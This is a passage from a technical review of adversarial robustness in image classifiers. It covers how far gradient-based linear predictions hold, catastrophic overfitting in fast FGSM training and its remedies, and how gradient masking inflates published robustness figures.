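mean cosine = average of cos(Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x), Ju)

The size ratio and the mean cosine both equal 1 for a linear encoder. The departure scale is the smallest η at which either one moves outside a set tolerance. With the most often used tolerance, 10%, this means the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the mean cosine drops below 0.9. The cosine test is looser than 10% suggests, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 differ by about 45% of that length.

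They report distances in grey levels. One grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. They tested seven trained encoders on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 2,048 random directions per image. The median departure scale ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, to 0.31 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. For three encoders trained as ordinary classifiers, it was 0.12 to 0.16. Rounding an image to 8 bits typically changes it by 0.29 grey levels, so for most of these encoders the linear prediction fails at changes smaller than the rounding error.

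The method looks reliable. On artificial encoders with known departure scales, the measured values were within 2% of the correct ones for every image.

The prediction fails because the Jacobian changes quickly along the path. In random directions, the embedding first moves further than predicted, because it is more sensitive a short distance from the image than at the image itself. The direction of its movement also keeps changing. In the three classifiers, that direction bore little relation to the initial one beyond about 0.3 grey levels, and at larger distances successive movements increasingly cancelled out. From the start, the embedding moved less than predicted in the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive. About one grey level from the image, the squared length of its movement was at most 3.2% of the predicted value.

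Training strongly affects the departure scale. During training, the median fell from 13.2 grey levels to 0.12 for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and from 6.9 to 0.16 for a vision transformer. For a ResNet-50, it fell only from 0.26 to 0.15. Szymkowiak and colleagues don't claim to know fully what determines the final range.

A gradient can still be useful well outside this range. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, changes every pixel by 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient. In tests, the network's score typically changed by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but the change had the right sign for at least 97.8% of images. Attacks mainly need the right sign, which helps explain how FGSM can fool an ordinary network by changing pixels by several grey levels.

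### Adversarial training and the linear range

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested whether the departure scale grows with the training budget, using ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, about the same as without adversarial training. The largest budget corresponds to about 3.3 grey levels, some 15 times the departure scale. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial training works by making the linear prediction hold further from the image, because the departure scale should then grow with the budget.

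The mean squared length of the predicted response fell by a factor of about 1,700 over the same range of budgets, or about 41 in length. These networks became much less sensitive to small changes, but they did not follow their linear prediction any further.

Beyond the departure scale, the squared response of the most strongly trained network peaked at 658 times the predicted value, compared with 2.6 times for the ordinary network. But its predicted value was about 1,700 times smaller than the ordinary network's, so even at that peak the squared response per unit of distance was only around 40% of what the Jacobian predicted for the ordinary network.

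The result is different for networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets. For ResNet-50, the departure scale rose from 0.23 grey levels to 0.46 at a training budget of 1/255, then fell to 0.38 at 4/255 and 0.09 at 8/255. Training at 4/255 roughly tripled it in two other architectures, from 0.13 to 0.42 in ConvNeXt-T and from 0.23 to 0.77 in a vision transformer. So the paper's statement that adversarial training doesn't extend the linear range holds for its ℓ2 networks but isn't true in general. In every case, the range is less than one grey level.

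### Why other studies find more linear networks

Several earlier studies concluded that adversarial training makes networks more linear. One of them, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), measured the error of a linear prediction of the features just before the last layer, which is almost the same quantity that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, this error was much smaller in adversarially trained networks, in both random and attack directions, for all perturbation sizes within the training budget.

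The studies differ in what they measured and how:

| Study | What it measured | Directions | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Curvature of the loss | All | The few large eigenvalues shrank sharply |
| Roth and colleagues | Absolute error in the features | Random and attack | Error much smaller |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Curvature of the loss divided by gradient size | Most curved | Fell from 271 to 64 |
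| Szymkowiak and colleagues | Relative error in the embedding | Random | Range unchanged for ℓ2 training; mostly longer for ℓ∞ |

The biggest difference is that Roth and colleagues measure absolute error, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measure relative error. If a network's response becomes 41 times shorter and its relative error at each distance stays the same, its absolute error also becomes 41 times smaller. The network would then count as more linear on Roth and colleagues' measure but not on the other.

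Absolute error is more relevant to an attacker, who has to move the embedding far enough to change the label. But it depends on the scale of the embedding. A network could halve its embedding and double the weights of its last layer, which would halve the absolute error without changing any predictions. Part of the 41-fold reduction could come from this kind of rescaling.

Roth and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the ℓ2 result. It applies to piecewise-linear networks when the perturbation budget is small enough to stay inside one linear piece and the adversarial loss measures how far the scores move. Under those conditions, PGD training is equivalent to penalising the most that the Jacobian can stretch a perturbation. This penalty shrinks the linear response but does not require the prediction to hold over a longer distance.

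Even so, the difference between absolute and relative error doesn't explain everything. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training also enlarged the linear pieces around test images, which shrinking the network's response alone wouldn't do. In a CIFAR-100 experiment by Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the average gradient norm by a factor of 2.5 and average normalised curvature, a relative measure, by a factor of 4.2. Multiplying these factors gives a rough tenfold reduction in absolute curvature. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that reduction came from a change in the response's shape rather than its size.

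Some of the remaining disagreement may come from comparing the loss with the embedding. The loss is a single number, whereas a ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 dimensions. An embedding can bend in ways that barely affect the class scores, and adversarial training penalizes this very little. The networks and datasets also differ, and no one seems to have measured all these quantities on the same set of networks.

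The choice of direction also matters. Teymourian and colleagues found that alignment was usually higher in random directions than in attack directions, where the loss tends to curve more. Adversarial training mostly acts on attacked points, so a test in random directions could miss much of its effect. This could explain part of the contrast with studies of the loss, but it can't explain why Roth and colleagues found a smaller error in random directions too.

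Szymkowiak and colleagues tested one attack direction on their ℓ2-trained networks using DeepFool, which steps to where the linear prediction places the nearest decision boundary. At every training budget, a first step longer than the departure scale almost never changed the label, while one well within it almost always did. When the first step fell short, DeepFool needed more steps, so the linear range affected how quickly the attack succeeded. Robust accuracy depends instead on how far the image had to move before its label changed.

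## Catastrophic overfitting, where clean accuracy rises as robustness collapses

Local gradient alignment matters most when training relies on a one-step attack. Adversarial training with FGSM takes far less computation than PGD training, but it works only while a single step finds inputs nearly as harmful as those PGD finds. Once it no longer does, a network can lose all its robustness to PGD within one epoch while its clean accuracy rises. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

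### How the one-step attack stops working

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through catastrophic overfitting, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within about one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Local gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

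The failure seems to go like this:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear within the budget. FGSM lands close to the worst point, and training on that point lowers the loss across the whole budget.
2. The loss begins to bend. It still rises as the attack leaves the image, but it peaks before the edge of the budget and then falls again.
3. FGSM always takes the full step, so it jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low.
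4. The attacked images are now easy to classify. The network in effect trains on clean data, its clean accuracy rises, and nothing pushes the peak back down.

Suppose the loss at a fraction t of the full step is 0.1 + 8t(1 − t). At the original image (t = 0) the loss is 0.1, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%. The slope there is positive, so FGSM takes the full step and lands at t = 1, where the loss is 0.1 again. PGD with steps a quarter as long reaches the halfway point, where the loss is 2.1 and the probability of the correct class is 12%.

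Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a real network by varying the FGSM step size after the collapse. The network had trained at 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply for steps of about 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so a weaker attack did more damage than a stronger one. They call this "epsilon overfitting".

### Why random starts help

To prevent catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues started from a random point within the budget, took an FGSM step of 1.25ε and clipped the result back to the budget. They suggested that this worked by making the training perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by altering PGD training so that it changed every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε. This removed most of the diversity, but robust accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary PGD training (50.6% and 50.5%).

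Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of α, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and a step size of α = 1.25ε, the typical perturbation size is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter perturbation. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start, both with early stopping. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached only 36.4%.

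Shortening the step only raises the perturbation budget at which catastrophic overfitting occurs. The random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Perturbation length also can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), is stable on the standard datasets even though it adds more noise and skips clipping, which should make perturbations longer.

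### A collapse caused by one filter

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Each filter is a small grid of weights applied to every patch of the image, followed by a ReLU. Around the sixth epoch, one filter became a kind of edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. On clean images its outputs were mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on.

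This is enough to turn the gradient. In a network with only that filter, and equal outgoing weights for every patch, local gradient alignment would be

(patches on both with and without noise) / √(patches on without noise × patches on with noise)

If 4 patches out of 100 are on for the clean image, 50 are on for the noisy image and 2 are on for both, the alignment is 2/√200, or about 0.14. In the real four-filter network, the alignment was 0.08 after the collapse. Setting the one filter to zero brought it back to 0.71, roughly its earlier value.

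Gradient alignment is high at the start, so training itself creates the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 for very wide networks of this type with random weights, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. However, they couldn't trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters.

### GradAlign

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

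Ω(θ) = average over (x, y) and η of [ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

Here η is uniform random noise within the budget. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Unlike the local linearity regularizer, GradAlign doesn't search for the worst point. But each update must differentiate an input gradient with respect to the weights, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

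Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and no early stopping. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, using a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
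| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the two FGSM methods that collapsed were 12 to 15 points more accurate on clean images than ten-step PGD training or GradAlign. Two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs. GradAlign's robust accuracy fell to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255 under AutoAttack, so the PGD attack had overstated it by 8 points at the larger budget.

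GradAlign seems to help mainly by preventing the collapse. At 8/255, two-step PGD didn't collapse, and adding GradAlign didn't help. On ImageNet at 4/255, plain FGSM training didn't collapse either, and robust accuracy was 30.6% without GradAlign and 30.5% with it. This fits the earlier finding that steady gradients alone don't make a network robust.

The result at 16/255 may also depend on the training setup. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at that budget and finished with no robustness to PGD. The two studies used different learning rates, and a λ large enough for one training schedule may be too small for another.

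### The collapse at the scale of batches

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which is too rarely to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between the last robust checkpoint and the next one, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the one-step and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. More frequent checkpoints showed that most of the drop in robustness happened within 75 batches.

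Pan also saved a running average w̄ of the weights w, updated after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse, and its cosine between 0.75 and 0.83. This is not very surprising, since the last 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average, so longer records are more informative. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

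Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1

At each point, Pan recomputed the attack and measured the training loss and robustness. For checkpoints after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along the path, mostly beyond α = 0.6. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does nothing to bring them back.

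The training loss may change more with the collapse than Pan's measurements suggest. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with 64% and gives each wrong class 4%. The lowest possible loss is then 1.44, while guessing all ten classes equally gives 2.30. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a band of 7.5% either side of a loss of 1.8 covers nearly a third of that range. The path also starts from the averaged weights rather than the network just before the collapse, so it doesn't measure how the collapse changed the loss. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, which didn't use averaging, the FGSM loss fell.

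Pan's theory also fits plain FGSM training poorly. It treats the drift as random noise, which would largely cancel in an average. But Pan accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too, which suggests that something in training does favour the collapse.

Images also don't all become vulnerable at once. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the runner-up. The order in which images became vulnerable was similar in a second, independent run (rank correlation 0.48).

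Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted the training images in each batch by the network's confidence and doubled the perturbation budget, from 8/255 to 16/255, for one quarter of them at a time. Doubling it for the lowest-confidence images tended to trigger catastrophic overfitting, while doubling it for the highest-confidence images did not. With finer groups, halving the budget for only the lowest-confidence images raised clean accuracy by about 1.1 points and PGD accuracy by 0.5.

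### Resetting the weights

To counter the collapse, Pan's method measures PGD accuracy on the validation images after each epoch and replaces the current weights with the averaged ones if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. This threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points.

The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. It needs an average that stays robust, so Pan used it with a training loss that adds two penalties on the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs with this loss collapsed without the reset, ending with about 92% clean accuracy and 7.5% under AutoAttack. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, about the same as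 multi-step PGD training at 50.49%.

The timing of the reset is critical. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and final accuracy was 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, chosen knowing when that seed would collapse, gave 50.0%, so the recovery came from the averaged weights themselves.

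Four successes are also weak evidence of reliability because, as Pan notes, they are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The method reached 27.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly beating multi-step training on both. But the reset never triggered in those runs, so those results are due to the penalties.

### Perturbations as hidden labels

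One collapsed CIFAR-100 network in Zhao and colleagues' backdoor paper labelled 39.4% of clean test images correctly and 47.4% of images attacked with FGSM, so the attacked images were easier for it than the clean ones. This is likely because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label.

The paper compares this with a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a label. In this analogy, the training method would accidentally produce a weak trigger. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the perturbations for each class from resembling their running average. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended with 80.8% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty,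 and 73.3% and 14.8% with it.

This is good evidence that similarities among a class's perturbations contribute to the collapse, though the mechanism is less clear. The penalty's formula uses only the signs of the gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the code presumably uses a smooth substitute. The measured perturbations also fit the analogy badly. Perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart in a stable network but overlapped almost completely after the collapse, which would make them a poor guide to the label. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

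Defences against backdoors also helped. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch allowed stable training to resume, although the collapse tended to return. Penalising weights far from the average size in their layer was a more lasting remedy and prevented the collapse in all three runs at 16/255, which ordinary weight regularisation did not.

Pan found more widespread damage. Restoring only the parts of the network that had changed most raised validation accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the 40.9% before the collapse. The two results are compatible if a few extreme weights help start the collapse but many others change before it ends.

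### SORA and the length of the step

The drift and backdoor accounts look at the weights and at the content of the perturbation. SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, instead tries to stop FGSM from jumping over the peak in the loss. Let g be the gradient before the attack step, g′ the gradient after it and p the sign of g. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after a step of length α. If the loss is quadratic, it peaks at a distance of

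α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

In the earlier example, the slope at the end of the full step is the negative of the slope at the start, so their ratio is −1. The formula then gives half the full step, which is where the peak is.

SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the resulting step size, α*, at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255 and a ratio of zero gives about 5/255. SORA then chooses a random step between zero and α* for each pixel value, so that the network can't adapt to one fixed distance. It uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches, so the adjustment, like PertAlign, adds almost no computation.

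On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap for nearly all of training, so the adaptive step had little effect. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the adaptive step reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random choice of steps barely changed it. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy on PathMNIST, while N-FGSM reached 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%.

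Teymourian and colleagues tested each method with a single published configuration on every dataset, which favours a method designed to need no tuning. But they also searched for better settings for the other methods and found none that did well on PathMNIST without doing much worse elsewhere.

### Are alignment penalties still competitive?

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 methods and trained them with the same network, schedule and data on each dataset. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, averaged over three runs, with training times in seconds.

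| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 2,943 | 21.21% | 18.81% | 19,270 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |

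GradAlign still prevents the collapse in this setting, but it is no longer competitive. N-FGSM gets about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a third of the time. LIET, which is designed to remove label information from the training perturbations, is 2 points more robust and takes less than half as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign is slower and less robust than multi-step PGD, the method it was meant to replace.

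ELLE, a penalty that encourages a locally linear loss and takes less compute, is unreliable on CIFAR-10. Its standard deviation is 25.3 points, about what two runs at 47% and a third that collapsed to 3% would give. NuAT, which penalises differences between outputs, does very well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the harder datasets.

The benchmark is a limited test of stability because Pan and Yao evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which can hide a later collapse. This is how plain FGSM training got 37.3% on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, though its lead over GradAlign is several times larger than the variation between runs on all three datasets.

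### Cause, symptom or warning sign

Alignment starts to fall before robustness does. In Pan's finer measurements, the cosine between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. In an FGSM run by Teymourian and colleagues, PertAlign and local gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. So the loss of alignment isn't just a by-product of lost robustness, although some earlier change could cause both.

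The GradAlign experiments are stronger evidence that alignment plays a causal role, because the penalty acts on it directly and usually prevents the collapse. But noisier attacks, limits on extreme weights and resets can also prevent the collapse without targeting alignment. They may work by keeping the loss locally linear, or they may act on something that happens before it curves. To find out, researchers would need to compare alignment batch by batch across all these remedies in the same setup.

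Robustness doesn't always collapse after alignment declines. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs at 2/255 and 4/255, alignment fell gradually over many epochs and the networks stayed robust. PGD training also seems to avoid collapse when alignment is poor, as it did in Durgule's network with a first-step cosine of 0.198.

Catastrophic overfitting is most plausibly a feedback loop. Once the loss curves enough for FGSM to miss the harmful inputs, training no longer keeps it close to linear, so it curves further and FGSM misses more. Gradient misalignment would then be both a result of earlier updates and a cause of later ones. This loop would explain why the collapse is so fast, but not what starts it. The backdoor account suggests one possible trigger, which is that a network can lower its training loss by using label information in the perturbations.

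Gradient alignment is a useful warning sign only if it is measured often. Statistics collected once per epoch showed a warning sign in only 3 of the 11 collapses Pan examined. Checking robustness with a weak attack is misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

Even frequent checks can miss a failure. At the end of training, one of Pan's collapsed networks still had a cosine of 0.854 and 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. On test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the gap to the network memorising the validation distribution, but the validation images weren't used to update the weights. At least part of the gap may come from the weaker, ten-step attack used on those images.

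## Gradient masking and how to detect it

A network can score well under PGD because few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or because PGD can't find them. The second case is gradient masking. PGD accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers also run other kinds of attack or examine how PGD failed.

### How a gradient stops being useful

The simplest cause is saturation, the rounding problem that the DLR loss in AutoAttack avoids. With class scores z and probabilities p, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

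∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇ₓz_i

Every term of the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1. If a two-class network scores the correct class 10 points above the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, so the gradient is small. That doesn't hinder an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's signs. Multiplying every score by 20 changes neither the predictions nor the adversarial examples, but it reduces the wrong class's probability to e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the gradient rounds to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

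Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design breaks the gradient. They describe three ways this happens:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful derivative.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network on every run. One gradient then reflects only one random draw.
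- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that process the image many times in a loop. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it is left at the end. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

They also found a way around each of the three. Against shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence as normal but replaces the broken step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For example, JPEG compression returns nearly the same image, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Against loops, the attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through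 it.

Masking can also arise without any unusual component. Training can leave the loss surface so uneven that attacks with few steps stall on small bumps or jump over peaks, as FGSM does after catastrophic overfitting. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work by Li and colleagues linking overestimated robustness in TRADES networks to masking caused by certain training settings.

### What stronger attacks did to published results

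Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but without a formal proof. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were Mądry's adversarial training and a close relative of it.

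Those attacks took expert work on each defence. In 2020, AutoAttack made strong testing routine, and many published figures fell. Of the 49 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested, eight lost more than 30 percentage points of their published robust accuracy. One MNIST network fell from 64.25% to zero. Of their nine results for defences with random components, seven fell by more than 10 points. Networks trained with well-known forms of adversarial training mostly lost 3 to 5 points, so the ranking changed. Several defences that had been reported as setting robustness records turned out to be less robust than Mądry's network.

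Using different kinds of attack mattered as much as using strong ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. On another, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut it to 20.4%.

### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five of them.

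A multi-step attack can do everything a single-step attack can, so it should never do worse. If single-step FGSM fools the model on more images than multi-step PGD, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

An attacker with full access to a network could ignore its gradient, so having the gradient can't be a disadvantage. If a gradient-free or transferred attack beats PGD, then PGD is missing adversarial examples. Normally the gradient-based attack is stronger, as on Mądry's network, where the gradient-free Square Attack left 53.1% accuracy and the gradient-based targeted DLR attack left 44.3%.

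Random sampling is an even cruder version of this test. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example for an image that PGD failed to break, PGD has missed an example that was easy to find.

The other two signs concern the attack's budget. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a much larger budget should cause the network to misclassify many more images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy that stays above zero means the attack is failing.

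If accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, the attack hasn't converged and the true robust accuracy is lower than the measured figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) counts such a fall as evidence that gradients aren't obfuscated. That is reasonable, because the extra steps are finding more adversarial examples, but the final figure is only credible once the curve flattens. Even then, it may still be too high, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off below the highest achievable loss, whatever the step size.

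These tests can show that a robustness figure is wrong but not that it is right. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some forms of masking don't produce them. The result also depends on how good the comparison attack is. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, which the paper concludes has masked gradients. SPSA's success against that model is informative. But it used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate for images with hundreds of pixels, so its failure against the other models is weak evidence that their gradients are sound.

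### Finding out why an attack failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) examines the attack's own record instead of comparing the attack with others. It describes six failures and a measurable indicator for each.

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over random draws |
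| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished attack | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Stuck attack | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

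The successes were discarded because of a programming mistake, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

Pintor and colleagues then re-examined seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Other researchers had already shown six of them to be weaker than reported. The seventh, deep neural rejection, was added to see whether the indicators also work on defences that detect and reject attacked images. The two middle columns show results for the automatic attacks from AutoAttack, and the last column shows results after applying the remedies.

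| Defence | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of attacked images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

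At least one indicator flagged each of the original evaluations. None flagged an ordinary network (0% robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%), so the indicators didn't react to every network or every failed attack. The automatic attacks were enough for some defences but not for JPEG compression or k-winners-take-all, a design that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Both needed an attack adapted to the defence, and the main limitation of a fixed test like AutoAttack is that it doesn't adapt.

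The last indicator, failure of an unlimited attack, is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also tested six well-regarded robust networks. The unlimited attack failed on between two and five of ten images for five of them, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which is probably too strong for the first five. An unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image, where the network never trained, without having missed any adversarial example within 8/255. Croce and Hein had tested two of the five. Square Attack left them with 66.6% and 55.5% accuracy, higher than the 59.5% and 41.7% left by the best gradient attack, so neither shows any sign of masking.

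### Why a correct derivative can still mislead

Programmers often check a gradient with finite differences. They move the input a tiny distance h each way along a direction v and compare the change in the loss with the gradient's prediction:

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h ≈ v·∇ₓL(x)

If the two sides agree, the code computes the derivative correctly. But this agreement gives little information about the loss 8/255 away, which an attacker needs to know.

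Suppose the loss along one direction is

L(t) = 0.45 + 0.05t − 0.02·sin(10t)

where t is the distance in units of 1/255 and the budget runs from −8 to 8. The loss has a gentle upward slope with small ripples on it. At the image, where t = 0, the ripples dominate and the derivative is −0.15. A finite-difference check with h = 0.001 gives the same number, so the gradient passes. FGSM trusts it and moves to t = −8, where the loss is only 0.03. PGD with very small steps stops on the first ripple, at a loss of 0.46. Yet at t = 8 the loss is 0.87. This is above log 2, so in a two-class network the label there is wrong.

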